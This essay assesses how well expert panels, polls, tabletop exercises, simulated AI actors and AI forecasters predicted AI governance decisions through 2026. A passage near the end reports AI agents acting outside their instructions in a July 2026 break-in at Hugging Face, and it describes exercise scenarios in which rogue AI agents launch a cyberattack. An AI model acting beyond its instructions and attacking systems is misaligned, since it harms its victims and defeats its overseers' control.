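Participants gave a 15% chance that the US would require companies to report large training runs by 2026. About half a year later, in October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required reports on runs above 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The forecast was poor if the government only had to impose a requirement before 2026, but very good if the requirement also had to be in force at the start of 2026.

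The first reading seems more natural. Participants may have underestimated the chance because they were thinking of Congress, while Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. So a forecaster should check what a president can already do under existing laws before judging a new rule unlikely.

Neither Biden's order nor any other US rule capped computing power by 2025. The two forecasts about such a cap were conditional on whether a moderate catastrophe came first, so only one of them can be scored. Officials often voiced concern about deepfakes and AI scams in 2023 and 2024, but it is debatable whether any of these was a catastrophe. The incidents of 2026 were a better test of the warning-shot argument, though they came after the deadline. By early December the government had responded with subpoenas and a voluntary accord, but no cap.

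The workshop also gave a 50% chance that three of the largest labs would jointly commit to "constrain capabilities development or deployment" before 2027. In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. That arguably counts as such a commitment, although each company set its own thresholds and the promise did not require any of them to slow down at the time.

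The September 2026 pledges to let in outside evaluators are weaker grounds for resolving the question than the Seoul commitments. Executives made the pledges in separate posts, and giving evaluators access does not limit what a lab builds. The White House accord was a joint document, but it promised controls and audits rather than restraint. Someone who doesn't count the Seoul commitments would therefore probably have considered the question unresolved in early December.

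The table gives the Brier score for each reading. For the limits on computing power, some event before 2025 counts as a moderate catastrophe under the broad reading but not under the narrow one.

| Event | Forecast | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Yes, 0.72 | No, 0.02 |
| Joint statement of restraint by three leading labs before 2027 | 50% | Yes, 0.25 | 0.25 if none by the deadline |
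| US limits on computing power by 2025, after a moderate catastrophe | 30% | No, 0.09 | Not scored |
| US limits on computing power by 2025, without one | 10% | Not scored | No, 0.01 |

The dispute over the joint statement doesn't change the forecast's score, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, but it does affect what a forecaster learns about labs. A forecaster who counts Seoul would conclude that leading labs can agree on restraint within a year or so, while one who doesn't would have seen no such agreement in over three years.

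Participants also favored export controls on AI models, which they defined as a ban on anyone in the US openly publishing a model above a certain level of power. They gave a 5% chance that the US would adopt this ban, together with restrictions on AI systems' access to model APIs, by 2027. The Commerce Department did use export controls in June 2026, but in a way participants had not identified. Its order covered two models that were not open, so it did not fit their definition.

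Metaculus concluded more broadly that the US was unlikely to take "meaningful" policy action before 2027, which it defined as action that reduces existential risk by a non-trivial amount. This forecast is harder to score than any of the others because people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will also disagree about whether a policy made it safer.

### A directive two days too late

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is much larger, with 339 experts who answer questions every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In the panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028,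 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Superforecasters also gave 50% by 2030.

If each date means the end of that year, these forecasts imply that the chance of a restriction is about 11% per year through 2028, 18% per year in 2029 and 2030, and 16% per year after that. They imply about a 6% chance for the second half of 2026.

Experts who expected an early restriction thought Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model showed that AI had become dangerous enough to justify one. They also pointed to Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which was due to let the European Commission restrict or recall general-purpose models from August 2026. Those who expected a later date argued that labs' voluntary restraint takes the place of government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company can release it.

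The US government issued its directive on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June, two days after the survey closed. But Anthropic had already released the models, so the directive did not restrict an initial release and the question stayed open.

Both groups of experts were partly right. The government was willing to restrict a model on safety grounds much sooner than the median forecast, but it acted after release, as the second group expected. A question about access rather than release would have resolved Yes within days. The directive doesn't show whether the 50% forecast was right or wrong.

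The institute said it would watch OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as a possible next case. *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discussed whether the government would clear GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5 first for release beyond a strict list of approved users. The directive covered Fable but not Sol. If officials ordered OpenAI to keep Sol off the market, that would fit the panel's question well, but if OpenAI chose to wait for their approval, the delay would look more like voluntary restraint. The public might not notice the difference.

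Other forecasters faced a similar problem with wording. In December 2025, the crowd in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave an 11% chance of new or expanded US export controls "explicitly targeting frontier AI model development" by 31 July 2026. Commerce's order was an export control, but it restricted access to finished models rather than their development. The forecast scores 0.79 if the order counts and 0.01 if it does not.

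The Forecasting Research Institute asked its next wave of questions between 16 June and 7 July, too early to show how the experts would respond to a full summer of incidents. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers that wave, lists subjects such as life expectancy, economic growth and how much users value AI, but no governance decisions.

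### How much to trust the experts

A median can hide a lot of disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found that, across the panel's questions, about half the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A median of 50% could mean that most experts are unsure whether there will be a restriction, or that half are nearly certain there will be and half are nearly certain there won't. The experts' written reasons help distinguish these cases. If the two groups disagree about whether voluntary restraint replaces regulation, for example, evidence on that point should bring their forecasts closer.

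Specialist knowledge seems to make little difference to accuracy. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters and domain experts for a tournament on risks to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their forecasts on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. That is some reason to take the superforecasters' answers on AI releases as seriously as the experts', though the tournament's questions covered much more than government decisions.

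Even careful researchers can misreport what their experts predicted. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses a question that asked panelists what share of the panel in 2030 would say AI progress had been "rapid". The institute first reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after the author pointed out the mistake. The two can differ widely. An expert who is sure that 40% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 40%, even though she sees no chance that a majority will choose it. The author also suspects that many panelists misread the question, in which case the corrected description may not match what they meant either.

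### Would an accident change governance?

The Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign policy organization, surveyed 362 people between April and June 2026. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports that more than 80% expected little coherence in AI governance by 2035, where full coherence means all major countries follow and enforce common rules. More than 70% thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and only 9% thought it would have minimal effect. The remaining respondents, up to a fifth, apparently expected an accident to make countries' rules more fragmented.

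Brandt and Segal's shorter summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, describes this result as more than 70% calling an accident "the most likely trigger for change". The full results don't support that, because respondents judged what an accident would do if it happened, not how likely one was. A similar share also expected the same effect from a binding international treaty.

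Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel suggest that governments may restrict AI even without a major accident. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2035. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 31% chance by 2035. The same panel gave a 75% chance that a major government would restrict a model's release by 2034. Even if every such disaster led to a restriction, at least 44 percentage points of that chance (75 − 31 = 44) must come from futures with no such disaster by then. This estimate is approximate because it multiplies medians, and smaller incidents could still trigger a restriction.

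The makeup of CFR's sample is another reason for caution. CFR recruited respondents from its own members and a network of foreign policy institutes. Among those who gave personal details, 84% lived in North America, 41% were at least 65, and 17% worked mainly in AI or computer science. The respondents may understand treaties better than the average AI researcher does, but they probably know less about how a lab or a state legislature would respond to an accident.

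### What European experts wanted and what they expected

The Delphi method collects experts' answers over several rounds, usually letting them reconsider after seeing the others' responses. A Policy Delphi uses the rounds to explore disagreements instead of seeking a single forecast. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used a Policy Delphi to study European AI governance.

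They invited 203 experts in April 2024. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 answered the second, which ended in June. Twelve people answered both, so 29 took part, mostly academics, policymakers and staff of think tanks and nonprofits. Only three came from industry. In the first round, the experts rated eight statements about the future from 1 to 5 for probability and again for desirability.

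| Statement | Average probability rating | Average desirability rating |
|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| Robust global AI governance will exist by the end of the decade | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| The EU will set up citizen panels or similar bodies for AI | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Safety concerns will lead to severe restrictions on larger models in the next few years | 2.7 | 3.3 |
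| EU rules will hinder innovation and drive companies abroad | 2.6 | 1.9 |

The experts in Ojanen and colleagues' study strongly wanted global governance and citizen panels but doubted that either would happen. Ojanen and colleagues conclude that the most desirable policies seemed among the least feasible. The ratings support only a weaker claim, because the statement the experts considered least probable, that EU rules would drive companies away, was one they disliked. Desirability and probability were also rated on different scales, so subtracting one from the other does not measure how disappointed the experts expected to be.

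The ratings cannot be scored as probabilities either, because a 3 meant "neutral" rather than 50%, and some statements had no firm deadline. Ojanen and colleagues say that events have since confirmed the experts' doubts that large models would be severely restricted. That is fair for the period up to their paper, but phrases such as "severely restricted" and "the next few years" are too vague to settle a bet without dispute.

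The second round shows why a forecaster should not treat experts' preferences as predictions. Four in five disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation, including codes of practice for general-purpose AI. A year later the European Commission published such a code. The experts also thought enforcement resources mattered most for keeping the AI Act effective as technology changed, and several criticized weak enforcement of the EU's data protection law. The EU's later delay of its high-risk AI rules suggests their concern about political commitment was reasonable. But the researchers had not asked how likely a delay was, so this doesn't count as a successful forecast.

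The study also departed from the usual Delphi method by letting newcomers join the second round and by not asking the experts to revise their first answers. It therefore doesn't show whether the experts would have changed their minds after reading one another's arguments.

### What the 2026 polls measured

Brandt and Segal cite a March 2026 survey in which 74% of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. This is good evidence of dissatisfaction, but people who want a ban on advanced AI could give the same answer as people who want labels on deepfakes. A politician could respond to either group and still leave most of the 74% unhappy.

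In the midterm exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. Lau and colleagues attribute a similar finding to NBC. The exit poll had a related problem because its question combined two subjects, so someone angry about a new data center's effect on electricity bills counted the same as someone worried about an AI agent breaking into a hospital. The percentage also doesn't show which policies those voters preferred, or whether AI mattered more to them than prices or immigration.

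Crowell & Moring list bills in Congress that could each count as a response to the voters' concerns. One would make data centers disclose their energy and water use. Another would require a way to shut AI systems down, and a third would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. The exit poll may be a reason to expect more bills and hearings on AI, but it barely helps a forecaster choose among these three.

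Votes soon after an election can make a poll look more predictive than it was. On 9 November, six days after the midterms, the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would protect electricity customers from data centers' costs and also change the federal permitting process. Senators had introduced the bill in September. The election may have won it a few supporters, but most of the 73 could easily have voted for it anyway.

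Asking people what they expect to happen gives different information from asking what they want. In the Forecasting Research Institute's ninth survey wave, members of the public gave a 35% chance of a major AI disaster by 2050, while experts gave 62%. The public may therefore support regulation for reasons other than thinking disaster is likely, such as concern about their jobs, their children or their electricity bills.

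### How far policy follows opinion

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed changes to US policy that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. The government made the change within four years about 30% of the time when a narrow majority supported it, and about 43% of the time when 80% of respondents did.

Moving from narrow to overwhelming support multiplies the odds of adoption by about 1.76. Suppose a forecaster gives a federal AI testing law a 20% chance, assuming a narrow majority supports it. If a poll then shows 80% support, she could raise her forecast to about 31%. She should not start from 43%, because pollsters tend to ask about proposals that are already prominent, and most bills in Congress are not. The finding that 74% want more AI regulation would justify a smaller change, because respondents were not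 endorsing any particular law.

Gilens and Page are better known for finding that the preferences of average citizens had almost no separate effect once their model included the preferences of affluent people and interest groups. Critics dispute how much this matters. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that majorities of the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90% of the proposals. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%.

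A forecaster may not need to settle the dispute over who influences policy. If rich and middle-income voters usually want the same thing, a poll of everyone can predict a law even if legislators listen only to the rich. The poll would predict badly where the groups disagree, so a forecaster should look for polls that report answers by income. For AI, she should also look at what companies want. California and Illinois passed safety laws that major labs had accepted, and a popular bill that all of them opposed would probably be less likely to pass.

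In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion with 39 policies in each state. They found that policy matched the majority's view only about half the time, but that a state was much more likely to have a policy when more of its residents supported it. These findings are compatible. Suppose that 20% of states adopt a policy where support is 60%, and 60% of states adopt it where support is 80%. If there are equally many of each, policy would match the majority only 40% of the time, but a forecaster could still use polls to identify the states that were three times as likely to adopt it.

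Most national surveys interview too few people in each state to measure opinion there directly, so Lax and Phillips estimated it with a statistical model that combines national survey answers with data on each state's population. Matthew Buttice and Benjamin Highton tested this technique in 2013 and found that its accuracy varied widely from one issue to another. A map of state opinion on AI built from a single national poll may therefore be inaccurate. If support were close to 75% everywhere, even an accurate map would not show which state was likely to act first.

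Lax and Phillips found that policy matched opinion more often on issues that received more public attention. AI received a lot of attention in the midterms, which is a reason to expect a closer match in 2027 than before. But legislators also have their own interests, which polls of voters don't measure. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees.

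Polls should predict best when voters make the decision themselves, because no committee can delay the proposal and a governor usually cannot veto the result. Crowell & Moring report that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers in November. That count leaves out the measures voters rejected, so it doesn't give a success rate. A forecaster could compare a poll on a measure's exact wording with the vote a few weeks later, which is a much easier test than waiting four years to see whether Congress acts.

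## Can simulations and AI forecasters predict how the deciders will respond?

A simulation puts people or AI models in the deciders' places and has them respond to one another, so it might reveal a reaction that nobody thought to ask about in a panel or poll of people outside the decision. But to use a simulation for forecasting, we need evidence that simulated deciders make the same choices as real ones.

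### Role-play and real disputes

The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested role-play on real conflicts, such as a pay dispute between nurses and their employer. Some participants read a description and judged what the parties would decide. Others, experts in game theory, applied their expertise. A third set, all students, played the parties and negotiated, and the researchers treated each group's decision as its forecast. Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, gives results for eight conflicts:

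| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Students' unaided judgment | 357 | 32% |
| Game theorists | 102 | 31% |
| Role-play by students | 105 | 62% |

Role-play was right about twice as often as either alternative. Green had added three conflicts of the kind they prefer in case the earlier cases had put game theorists at a disadvantage. *Assessing Game Theory* (Armstrong, 2002) argued that the design of an earlier round of this research had, if anything, favored game theory. A payoff table like the earlier one for two racing labs can clarify what a choice depends on, but these results are a reason not to trust it to predict what a particular lab will do.

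Acting out a conflict seems to help people predict its outcome. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) found that thinking hard about each party's role did not improve people's forecasts, while groups that acted out the same nine conflicts were right 60% of the time. Forecasters who systematically compared a conflict with similar past ones were right 45% of the time, which was also better than unaided judges. A good set of past cases may therefore provide some of the benefit with less effort.

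There are several reasons to be cautious about role-play forecasts. In *Role Play Works*, participants chose the most likely decision from a list, which real forecasters don't have. In May 2026, few people listing possible US responses to a new AI model would have included an order barring all foreign nationals from using it. The 105 role-play forecasts also covered only eight conflicts. If the method had been right about five conflicts and wrong about three, the 95% range for its accuracy on new ones would be 30% to 86%. Finally, much of the evidence comes from two researchers who recommend the method.

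### Tabletop exercises about AI

In a tabletop exercise, participants play governments, companies and sometimes the AI itself, and respond to a crisis the organizers designed. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes an exercise with about a dozen players. One played the US president, another represented the entire AI safety community, and the writer played a rogue AI. An exercise this small has to treat a group as a single decider even when its members disagree.

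Other exercises use people closer to the real decisions. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which rogue AI agents launched a global cyberattack. Participants acted as a committee of the US National Security Council, and their preferred responses depended on whom they blamed for the attack.

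No published study appears to have scored a tabletop exercise against later events. RAND's Girven, describing 52 runs of nine scenarios, says the goal is "not prediction but preparedness." The closest thing to such a test is a review of AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. About a year after its publication, the forecasting company FutureSearch saw an unnerving number of parallels with real events, though a reader who looks for parallels in a long story will usually find some. FutureSearch acknowledged that it could not measure how many details the story got right.

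In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, as in the cyberattack scenario, AI agents acted outside their instructions. But the real agents attacked far fewer targets, and OpenAI soon identified them as its own. The subpoenas and voluntary accord that followed are therefore weak evidence about whether the players' choices were realistic.

Organizers' choices can also decide the result. In one AI exercise, humans won easily when the organizers made the US government unusually competent and worried about AI, but the AIs won easily when China's government had those traits instead. The difference may reflect a real gap in the two countries' power over AI development. But each result depends on a government having those traits, and someone still has to estimate how likely that is.

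Human exercises are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to give some of the roles to AI. George Mason University's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a NATO exercise about the Arctic that tested whether an AI playing the adversary could help planners. Planners may find an AI adversary useful even if it doesn't behave as the real one would, so forecasters need to test its accuracy separately.

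### Testing simulated actors against the record

Le, Bui and colleagues built such a test in *GPS-BENCH* (September 2026). They collected 1,233 laws, orders and other policy instruments, most of them about AI. For 679 cases, people used cited evidence to record which actors a measure affected, what those actors did, and whether they gained or lost. An AI model labeled another 4,235 records, mainly to provide more training data.

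The system gathers each measure's provisions, the events that led up to it, and records of the actors' earlier behavior, such as votes and lobbying. A language model then predicts whether the measure will pass, which of 34 roles (such as regulators, startups or insurers) it will affect, and whether each affected role will gain or lose. The researchers used cases from before 2024 for training and later ones for testing.

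They compared several ways of making the predictions. In the simplest, the model covers every actor in a single answer. In the simulations, copies of the model each play one actor. The copies either answer alone, revise their answers after seeing the others', or exchange messages over several rounds.

The scores need some explanation. Balanced accuracy, used for passage, averages the share of adopted measures and the share of failed measures that the model gets right, so always predicting failure scores 0.50. The F1 score, used for affected roles, combines precision (how many of the roles it names are really affected) with recall (how many of the affected roles it names):

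F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For gains and losses, the researchers average the F1 scores for the two answers. All three measures have a maximum of 1.

| Prediction | Method | Score | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it pass? | Single answer, measure only | 0.80 | 0.86 (jurisdiction alone) |
| | Single answer, with earlier events | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Who is affected? | Single answer | 0.39 | About 0.25 (name every role) |
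| | Actors answering alone | 0.28 | About 0.25 |
| | Actors after one revision | 0.27 | About 0.25 |
| Do they gain or lose? | Single answer | 0.77 | 0.39 (always the commoner answer) |
| | Actors answering alone | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| | Actors after one revision | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| | Actors after three rounds of messages | 0.70 | 0.39 |

The 0.25 baseline comes from the researchers' figure that a typical measure affects about five of the 34 roles. Simulated actors score barely above it, because a model playing an interested party tends to label every measure as affecting that party.

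The 0.89 for passage is less impressive than it looks because, by the researchers' count, only 14 of 558 AI-related bills in Congress since 2015 (2.5%) became law. Knowing only that a measure is a federal bill, someone could predict failure and usually be right. Reading the measure and the events before it improved on the jurisdiction baseline by only three points.

### Why training on the record helped

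Le and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, training it further on earlier cases, and its score for predicting gains and losses rose from 0.60 to 0.72. On a larger set with broader roles, it scored 0.85, while two much bigger models that were only given information from similar past cases in their prompts scored 0.58 and 0.66. An AI model supplied some of the answers in the larger set, so part of the 0.85 may reflect agreement with that model.

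The fine-tuned model probably did well because it had learned how different kinds of measures affected different kinds of actors. A simulated actor without that training has to work out the effect from its own point of view, even though its gains and losses often depend on how the measure affects others. For example, a rule that restricts online platforms may benefit consumers because it hurts the platforms. Writing a more detailed character for each actor raised two models' scores but cut a third's from 0.61 to 0.45. Adding examples of past effects brought the third model up to 0.72.

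Le and colleagues' evidence doesn't fully support their claim that fine-tuning is the strongest method, because the fine-tuned model's scores can't be compared directly with the simulated actors' scores, which come from a different test set. On the simulated actors' test set, a single answer from a model with no extra training scored 0.77. The results do show that fine-tuning helped the small model and that splitting a model into actors usually made its predictions worse.

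This seems to conflict with the research on human role-play, where interaction helped and just thinking about the roles did not, possibly because people in a heated negotiation change their positions, while AI actors mostly don't. Le and colleagues analyzed over 4,000 messages and found that 77% of the actors approached already agreed with the sender.

### What the models may have remembered

A model trained after a law passed may repeat the outcome from its training data instead of predicting it. Le and colleagues checked for this leakage by asking models about six outcomes from 2023 or later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got all six right. They mainly used GPT-3.5 because its training data supposedly ended in September 2021, but it still got four right.

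The researchers also acknowledge that their summaries give away the outcome of most US bills. When two other models saw only the titles of 329 US bills, their balanced accuracy was 0.51 and 0.55, close to guessing. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because titles contain less information than summaries and knowing the jurisdiction helps much less when all the bills are from the US. The researchers label the highest passage score, 0.96 for a simulation with many actors, as contaminated.

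A clean test will be possible soon, because the team has saved 68 dated predictions about pending measures and will score them after Congress adjourns on 3 January 2027. But if nearly all of those measures fail, the scores will mostly show whether the models had learned to predict failure.

For linked decisions, the most useful prediction is what each actor will do. The main results don't include scores for this, but an appendix does, for 2,466 cases in which a model could choose any of 15 actions, such as lobbying or suing, or none. The best F1 score was 0.25, compared with 0.12 for always predicting that the actor would comply. In about half the cases, the actor took no public action. The model with the best score rarely predicted this, identifying at most 5% of such cases in related tests. A forecaster who relied on this model would expect far too many responses.

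Errors also build up when one prediction depends on another. In another test, one model predicted an actor's response, and a second model used that prediction to infer whether the actor gained or lost. The second model was right 62% of the time, the same as always giving the more common answer.

### The 2022 chip controls

On 7 October 2022, the US barred exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. Le and colleagues had ten simulated actors take a position on the controls. The table compares four of those positions with what happened later. "Calibrate" means adjusting the controls to allow more sales.

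| Actor | Predicted position | Predicted effect | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive | Expand the controls | Gain | Tightened them in October 2023 |
| US chipmakers | Calibrate | Loss | Lobbied for adjusted limits; Nvidia later wrote down $5.5 billion |
| Chinese government | Keep them, as a spur to self-reliance | Gain | Restricted exports of gallium and germanium in 2023 |
| Allied toolmakers | Calibrate | Loss | Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking tools in 2023 |

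The two American predictions fit well. The Chinese one misses the retaliation, because the actors took positions on the US controls instead of choosing countermeasures. The last row groups the Dutch company ASML with Japan and South Korea, although companies and governments can want different things.

The ten actors then sent one another 270 messages, but no actor changed its position. In another version of the simulation, they could propose deals. The simulated US executive, acting alone, had favored extending the controls to two Nvidia chips, the A800 and H800. The simulated chipmakers offered it data on how well China could replace American chips, and asked for legal protection for chips that met the rules. The executive agreed to calibrate the limits instead. In October 2023 the real government extended the controls to both chips, so bargaining had made the simulation less accurate on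 this decision.

The example also contains a likely leak. Le and colleagues say they restricted the actors' records to information from before 7 October 2022, but Nvidia had not announced either chip by then. The information about the chips presumably came from the model's training data.

The instructions also affected which coalitions formed. In a version with 13 actors, 77 coalitions formed and none included both a US and a Chinese actor. When the researchers told each actor to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions did. Coalitions on other measures were not always realistic. For example, the simulated OpenAI and Anthropic joined the same coalition on California's SB 1047, although the real companies had disagreed about it.

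### Asking AI for a probability

A forecaster can also ask a model directly for a probability, without a simulation. In May, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reported on a 2025 test that gave three models 568 questions Metaculus had already resolved. The models saw only each question and its background text.

| Forecaster | Brier score, all 568 questions | Without 154 likely leaks |
|---|---|---|
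| Metaculus community | 0.084 | 0.100 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.161 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.182 | 0.248 |
| GPT-4o | 0.183 | 0.242 |

People did much better, partly because they could follow the news while a question was open. Without the likely leaks, two of the models scored about the same as always forecasting 50%. All three models overestimated the probability of events, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. On geopolitical questions, the average overestimate was about 7 points, similar to that of Metaculus users before ChatGPT.

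These results don't show how AI forecasters compare with people on political questions now. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and newer models that can search the news may do far better. The questions also covered subjects other than politics, such as health and economics. A fair comparison would have current models and people forecast the same open political questions at the same time.

### Why ten models are worth little more than one

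Averaging forecasts helps when forecasters make different mistakes, because some of the mistakes cancel out. But if ten models rely on the same misleading report and all rate a bill's chances 20 points too high, their average will also be 20 points too high.

Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the three models' errors. For n equally accurate forecasters whose errors have correlation r, the number of independent forecasters they are worth is:

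n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

| Forecasters | Error correlation | Worth this many independent ones |
|---|---|---|
| 3 models | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| 10 models | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| 10 people | 0.20 | 3.6 |
| 10 independent forecasters | 0 | 10 |

Spiro gives 1.3 for three models, slightly more than this standard formula does. Adding more models with the same correlation can't raise the figure above 1 ÷ 0.77, or about 1.3. Two people whose errors have a correlation of 0.20 count as 1.7 independent forecasters.

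The comparison probably exaggerates how much the models share mistakes. If two forecasters correctly give each of several bills a 70% chance, both will be 30 points too low on every bill that passes and 70 points too high on every bill that fails. Their errors will match perfectly, although neither has made a mistake. Some of the 0.77 comes from this unavoidable uncertainty. Spiro's range for people, 0.1 to 0.3, also comes from earlier research rather than the same Metaculus questions. But the models' shared habit of overestimating how likely events are is a real mistake, and averaging their forecasts does not remove it.

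Simulations have the same problem. When one model plays all 34 roles, a mistake about how Congress works can affect every actor, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

People who consult the same models could also start making the same mistakes. Spiro looked for this effect in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but this could be because forecasts were generally moving toward the true outcomes. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, so it can't rule out that some forecasters were already copying the models.
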